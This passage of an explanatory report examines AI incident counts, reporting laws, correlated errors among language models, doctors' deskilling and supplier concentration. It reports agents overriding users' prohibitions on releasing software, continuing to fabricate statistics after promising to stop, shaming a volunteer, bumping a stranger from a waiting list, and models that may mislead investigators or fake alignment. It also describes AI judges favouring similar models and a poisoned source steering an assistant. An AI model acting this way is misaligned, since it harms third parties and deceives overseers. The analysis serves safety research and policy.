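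In the last row, AI is half as likely to go wrong on any given task, but there are twice as many incidents. A defender of incremental release would be right to cite the falling rate as evidence that developers are learning, and a critic would be right to cite the 20,000 incidents and the fourfold growth in use. A business deciding whether to give an agent one more task should look at the rate, while a bank planning how many failures its fraud team can handle in a day should look at the total.

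A count of AI incidents can fall even as AI goes wrong more often. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and people notice 10 per cent of them, giving a count of 100. If the number of incidents doubled but the AI hid them better, so that people noticed only 4 per cent, the count would drop to 80.

Developers have some of the missing denominators. They know roughly how many tasks their agents perform and could publish the number, as Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive. But tasks vary more than miles do. If agents move from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour ones, incidents per task may rise while incidents per hour fall, so developers would also have to report hours and permissions.

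Even a perfect count of use would not correct for changes in reporting. One solution is to have the same auditor review a random sample of agent sessions every month, using the same criteria. If the auditor found problems in 1 per cent of sessions in January and 0.5 per cent in June, that would be good evidence of improvement, however many incidents people posted on X. The auditor would also have to check that problems weren't just harder to detect in newer models.

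### Severity, repeats and repairs

Incremental release is meant to let people learn from faults while they are still small. Whether this is happening depends less on the total number of incidents than on how bad the worst ones are, whether the same faults recur, and whether anyone fixes them.

The Observatory's scores look encouraging at first:

| Score | Incidents, October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
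| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

But the score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a 5 may be a trivial act with a clear screenshot or a worrying one with a partial screenshot. The single 8 was an agent that offered code to matplotlib, which is widely used software, and published a blog post shaming the volunteer who rejected it. The scale also can't show a heavy tail, because it has a ceiling and an 8 could do ten times as much harm as a 5 or ten thousand times as much.

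Counting incidents can hide how much of the total loss comes from a single one. When a stranger asked one agent in the collection for a small cryptocurrency payment, it sent tokens worth about $270,000. If the other 697 incidents had cost an average of $100 each, this one would account for 79 per cent of the total loss. Other agents deleted two and a half years of students' work and caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think that incompetence may explain the most harmful cases better than scheming does. Developers need to know which was the cause to prevent similar incidents.

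Eastern Eye reports that most of this year's incidents did no significant harm, but that the Observatory is grading a growing share as more severe, based on how deceptive or misaligned the behaviour was rather than how much damage it did. In one case, an agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. This behaviour is worrying even though it harmed very few people, and it could be disastrous in a hospital's appointment system.

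MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm because it uses language models to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by severity. But it can only classify incidents the editors have entered, and news coverage favours dramatic cases. Severe incidents are therefore more likely than mild ones to be in the database, so the average entry is more severe than the average failure.

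Repeated faults are hard to see in these collections because the editors and researchers try not to count the same incident twice. The Observatory's method can merge posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their descriptions are similar enough. This prevents one viral story from being counted many times. But if two users lose their files to the same fault a month apart, the method may count both losses as one incident, which hides the evidence that the developer hadn't fixed the fault after the first.

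Even so, some repeated mistakes are visible. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many cases of coding agents trying to release software to the public after users had forbidden it. After a user caught another agent inventing statistics, the agent promised to stop but kept doing it.

Reports sometimes lead to repairs. The coding company Replit changed its agent after a user's complaint on X attracted wide attention. In July 2025 xAI responded quickly when its chatbot Grok reportedly praised Hitler. The AI Incident Database's editors contrast that case with less conspicuous harms that received much less scrutiny. But publicity is a poor way to choose which faults to fix, because shocking and easily understood failures attract more of it, while a subtle fault shared by thousands of users may attract little.

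A collection of AI incidents can measure whether developers learn only if it tracks each fault after the first report. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents this quarter. Of the first developer's incidents, 90 are of kinds it has never seen before, while 90 of the second's repeat faults it said it had fixed. Only the second is clearly failing to learn, which the totals don't show. The first may be learning well, or its product may be changing too fast for anyone to keep up.

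### Gaps in the reporting rules

Laws already require AI developers to report some incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion was an early test of these laws, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, finds that the laws worked badly. California officials said the intrusion didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

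The brief recommends that the rules cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both changes matter for incremental release because a near miss is the least harmful kind of failure to learn from, and several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer could use. GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent, since an investigator can't explain an intrusion without knowing which agent did what.

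New York's RAISE Act applies to models that took a lot of money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang point out that neither is a good measure of what an agent can do once someone connects it to tools. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see how people use it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend to the companies that host, adapt and deploy models.

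They also note that there are no standards for what an incident report or a later analysis should contain. Without such standards, one company may report 700 agents as one incident while another reports each agent separately, so adding their figures would be meaningless.

Reporting can put a company at a disadvantage, because a developer that finds and reports 50 faults may look worse than a rival that never checks. Matias and Zhang warn that the New York law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They want to make reporting less of a burden and to set strict rules on conflicts of interest. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and honestly. The protection would need limits, or a company could escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it quickly.

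Better reporting rules will make incident counts harder to interpret for a while. If a state starts requiring reports of near misses, its count could rise from 10 to 1,000 in a year even if AI became safer. Regulators could avoid some of the confusion by continuing to publish a separate count of incidents covered by the old rules.

The EU's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. That is fast enough for an investigation but too slow for an emergency, when Shaffer Shane and colleagues think responders may need to know within hours or even minutes. The Observatory also wants governments to have emergency powers to temporarily restrict AI services, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

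### What independent investigators could add

Airlines became safer partly because investigators looked for causes and regulators could make every airline act on the findings. For AI, GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, followed by checks that developers have made the changes they promised. An investigator would ask why a safeguard failed and where else the same weakness exists, and a count of incidents can't be used to answer either question. An investigator might also have connected the warnings that OpenAI's staff handled one at a time before the Hugging Face intrusion.

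Investigators could not study tens of thousands of episodes as thoroughly as a plane crash, but they could examine the ones that look worst and a random sample of the rest. If a random sample of 300 from 30,000 episodes includes nothing serious, then by the rule of three up to 1 per cent of the episodes, or 300, could still be serious. To reduce that limit to 30, investigators would have to examine 3,000 episodes and find nothing serious among them.

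The evidence is also less trustworthy than flight recorder data. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators would need logs that the agents couldn't alter, and they would have to check a model's account of its own motives.

Another difficulty is that a developer may replace a model before investigators finish their report. Aircraft of the same type fly for decades, so a report that takes a year can still protect many passengers. But a developer that replaces its model every three months will have done so four times in that year. Investigators would have to work much faster or concentrate on what carries over between models, such as training methods, permissions and how staff respond to alerts.

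## Measurements of shared errors and growing reliance on AI

Researchers can measure two factors in a large shared failure before it happens: how often different AI models make the same mistake, and how much worse people do a task once they are used to having AI. Most of the measurements come from exam questions and one medical procedure, so it is hard to say what they imply for a bank or a power grid.

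### Different models, same wrong answers

A business that uses one AI model to check another relies on the two to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions that both got wrong. Random guessing among the wrong options would produce matches 33 per cent of the time in the first set and 13 per cent in the second, but the actual rates were 60 and 42 per cent.

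Models from the same company matched only about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

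Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accurate models often agreeing because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1 per cent, so they would agree on 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

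Better models can share fewer mistakes in total even when they share a larger fraction of them. Suppose two older models each get 40 questions in 100 wrong and give the same wrong answer to 10 of them. Two newer models each get 10 wrong and give the same wrong answer to 5. Comparing the older models' answers would expose 30 of the first one's 40 errors. With the newer models, users would see fewer errors, but the same comparison would expose only 5 of the first one's 10.

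The pattern also appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses in 400 cases where they already had a trusted answer. They converted the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of a majority vote |
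|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five smaller open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If two judges are each wrong 8 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong about 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent. The second judge therefore misses about three in five of the first one's errors.

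Copies of one model are even less useful as a check. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (a 2026 paper on AI forecasters) estimates that ten copies of the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one copy alone.

### Questions that defeat every model

Correlations between pairs of models can miss the failures that matter most, those that all the models share. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, all three get the first question right, and a different pair gets each of the other questions wrong. In another case, all three get the first question wrong, and a different single model gets each of the others wrong. In both cases, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair fails together on one, so the correlations are identical, even though all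 three models fail at once only in the second case.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for such failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2 per cent, more than twice the 2.1 to 2.3 per cent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Because the count is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. An error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once, and a few such errors would change the result a lot.

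A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

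### Hard questions or shared flaws

Some questions are hard for everyone, so models could fail on the same ones without sharing any flaw. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) estimated how hard each question was and adjusted for it. Much of the excess agreement measured with Kim's and Goel's methods then disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it simply look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone, and the similarity appeared only after Jo and colleagues added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

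Why two models share an error hardly matters to a business choosing a second model, because the business gets the same wrong answer twice either way. The reason matters more when the business is deciding whether to add a human check, because people may catch an error that comes from a flaw in how the models were built, but may also fail on a question that is hard for everyone. People's errors aren't fully independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which teams of programmers who worked separately still made correlated mistakes.

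Some of the highest correlations result partly from the method. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. But two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to everything would also have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error on every question.

In contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. With so few tasks, the true figure for Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Even so, the result suggests that strong models share errors more on some kinds of task than on others.

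### When shared errors become shared decisions

Developers increasingly use AI to grade AI, including when they decide whether a new version is good enough to release. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge marked 71 per cent of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67 per cent for a rival, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small model had scored 41 per cent and the rival 51. A developer that grades its new model with a similar one may therefore overlook faults that the two models share.

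Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would be expected to get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, and if every firm had used the same model, 75 per cent would have got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, and good recruiters would have rejected them too. In a fuller simulation where each firm filled one job, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from.

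### Whether safety methods fail together

Developers also combine several safety methods in the hope that one will work where another fails, an approach called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures were independent, but once in ten cases if they always coincided.

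Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI behave as people intend with seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. The same five conditions could defeat all three:

- AI capabilities jump suddenly or become extreme.
- The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares people's goals.
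- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly elsewhere.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The last condition could make six of the seven methods fail. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity. They think only the last condition could make both fail.

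This is much weaker evidence than the exam results because Dung and Mai judged the methods from the literature and did not test them. They call the analysis "highly exploratory", and it has at least one inconsistency. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Counting shared failure conditions also ignores how likely each one is. Two methods that share five very unlikely conditions could be safer together than two that share one likely condition.

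### Doctors without their AI

The best-known measurement of dependence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, they compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

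The researchers told The Hospitalist that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall in detection rates was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. That could mean that good doctors had more skill to lose. But if some centres had high rates partly by luck in the first three months, their rates would tend to fall in the next three even without AI.

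Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so changes in season or in the mix of patients could explain some of the decline. They concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, as quoted by HMP Global Learning Network. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that using AI makes doctors perform worse when they work without it. A 6-point drop within months is a good reason to run better studies, but one study can't establish that AI has the same effect in other countries or professions.

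Patients could still be better off overall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 32 per cent of patients when they use AI and 22.4 per cent when they don't. If AI is available for 95 per cent of procedures, the overall rate is 31.5 per cent, higher than the original 28.4 per cent. The overall rate would fall below the original only if AI were unavailable for more than 37 per cent of procedures. However, the benefit of the AI is uncertain. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports that randomised trials found that AI increases detection, but more recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned this.

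A hospital can also postpone most colonoscopies during an outage. Dependence on AI is more dangerous when the work can't wait, and when many workplaces lose the same system at once.

### A few suppliers for many users

Three providers account for more than 80 per cent of AI agent deployments, so the largest must have at least about 27 per cent. Business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues, so a failure affecting the same share of the market now affects much more work. Market share is only a rough guide to harm, though. The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed less than 1 per cent of Windows computers but stopped many critical services.

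A customer may not know how much it depends on one provider. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and a bank or hospital buys the result. Two products with different names can therefore contain the same model. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn that organisations that look independent can share a hidden weakness in this way. In their example, an attacker corrupts a source that an electricity operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching step. The operator, under time pressure, accepts it because it looks routine. Thapa and colleagues describe how a failure could spread but do not measure how often it does.

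Customers may not be able to switch to a rival provider in a large outage. If a provider with 40 per cent of all use goes down and its customers move to its rivals, those rivals must suddenly handle 67 per cent more work. Requests could queue up, as they did for Waymo's remote workers. Customers who chose the same rival as their backup would all find it overloaded on the same day.

### Near misses and coincidences

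A single event will rarely show how likely a shared failure is. Suppose security researchers find a serious flaw in a programming language that most websites use, the language's developers release a fix, and a week passes without a mass attack. That would show that a flaw can exist across much of the web without causing visible failures, and that defenders can sometimes find it before attackers do.

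A flaw in ordinary software wouldn't show that AI models fail together. Even if it caused little harm in a week, the next flaw could cause more, because the outcome depends on who finds a flaw and how fast people repair their sites.

Using AI to search for such flaws may create a related problem. If everyone searches with similar models, everyone may miss the same ones.

Clusters of outages are also hard to interpret. For example, five large organisations might have outages in the same week, and investigators might find no link between them.

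This coincidence may or may not be surprising, depending on how often outages of this size happen. If the average is one a week, there is about a 17 per cent chance that at least one week in a year will have five or more. If the average is one a month, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. The average depends on which outages count as large, and people tend to decide that after noticing a cluster.

The outages could also have a common background cause but different triggers. For example, if AI made software flaws easier to find, organisations might rush to patch them. Hasty patches can cause outages, and rushing would leave less time for the small trials that catch a bad update.

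### How insurers and regulators see the risk

Insurers have a financial reason to care about correlated errors, because one fault in a widely used model could bring claims from all its users at once.

Trout and colleagues consider correlated losses a serious risk and think AI agents are becoming harder to insure. Agents' abilities are growing faster than their reliability, and the worst incidents are getting more severe. They advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as losses from the failure of a model provider. Businesses would then bear the kind of loss most likely to hit them all at once.

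Many insurers seem less worried. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, however, only one in five businesses reported mature controls on autonomous agents. The surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so the gap is suggestive at most.

Trout and colleagues expect that insurers could offer billions of dollars in AI cover by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. This could make AI safer if insurers demand good safeguards. In one survey, 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. Insurance would remove some of that fear, so it could also increase dependence on AI. Premiums would need to rise when many customers rely on the same model.

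The reaction to an AI disaster could do more economic damage than the disaster itself. Trout and colleagues warn that $100 billion of direct damage from AI could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

Financial regulators are also still working out who would be responsible for decisions made through AI. The Mills Review, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in 2026, warns that the regulator may be unable to identify a responsible person. Reed and colleagues add that a bank may not know about weaknesses known to the model's developer, and that checking decisions afterwards is a poor way to control fast autonomous systems. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes how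 this could become a market-wide problem if institutions with similarly trained models all buy or sell together in a crisis and make prices swing further. Trout and colleagues want the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority and Lloyd's to commission detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, which would at least give supervisors a rough idea of the possible losses.

### Choosing a backup that fails differently

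A second supplier can protect a business against an outage even if its model makes the same mistakes as the first, provided it runs on separate computers and has room for new customers. Protection against wrong answers is harder to get. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original model. Pairing a model that tended not to reach a verdict with one that usually did helped more, though the experiment covered only six arrangements.

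Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict which models make the same mistakes than comparing their suppliers. They compressed texts written by 38 models, much as a computer makes a zip file. If two models' texts compress much better together than apart, they share patterns. The least similar pairs by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. But the overall relationship was modest, so the method is better for shortlisting models than for making a final choice.

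Using different models together can improve results. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between different models indicated the right answer better than a single model's check, up to a limit set by the errors they shared. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of advanced models and weaker open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. But weak models make many mistakes, and in their main test a vote among the three best models was more accurate than a vote among the larger mixed group. The mixed group did better on a second set of questions about safety, where the best models were less accurate. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single model when people could check the answers.

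A business can measure how much two models' errors overlap on its own work. The invoice company could run both models on 1,000 old invoices whose correct details it knows. If each model misreads 20 invoices, and 12 of those are the same invoices, comparing their outputs would reveal 8 of the first model's 20 errors. This test is cheap, but it can't show how the models would respond to an attack that isn't in the old invoices.

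A human check has to be independent too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that the way a company organises a review can easily destroy the reviewer's independence. For example, a clerk who sees the assistant's answer before reading the invoice may simply confirm it. The clerk could instead read a random sample of invoices and enter the amounts before seeing the assistant's answers.

Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what AI can do in critical infrastructure and keeping safe ways of working without it. These help only if staff can still use them, and the colonoscopy study suggests that past experience may not be enough to ensure that. To maintain doctors' skills, a hospital could have them do some procedures without AI, but the study can't show how many they would need.

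One hospital would also struggle to notice the decline. By the formula Microsoft uses for its Office trials, reliably detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent takes about 840 unaided procedures before the change and 840 after. The four Polish centres together had slightly fewer than that. Hospitals would have to pool their results and start counting before they introduced the AI.
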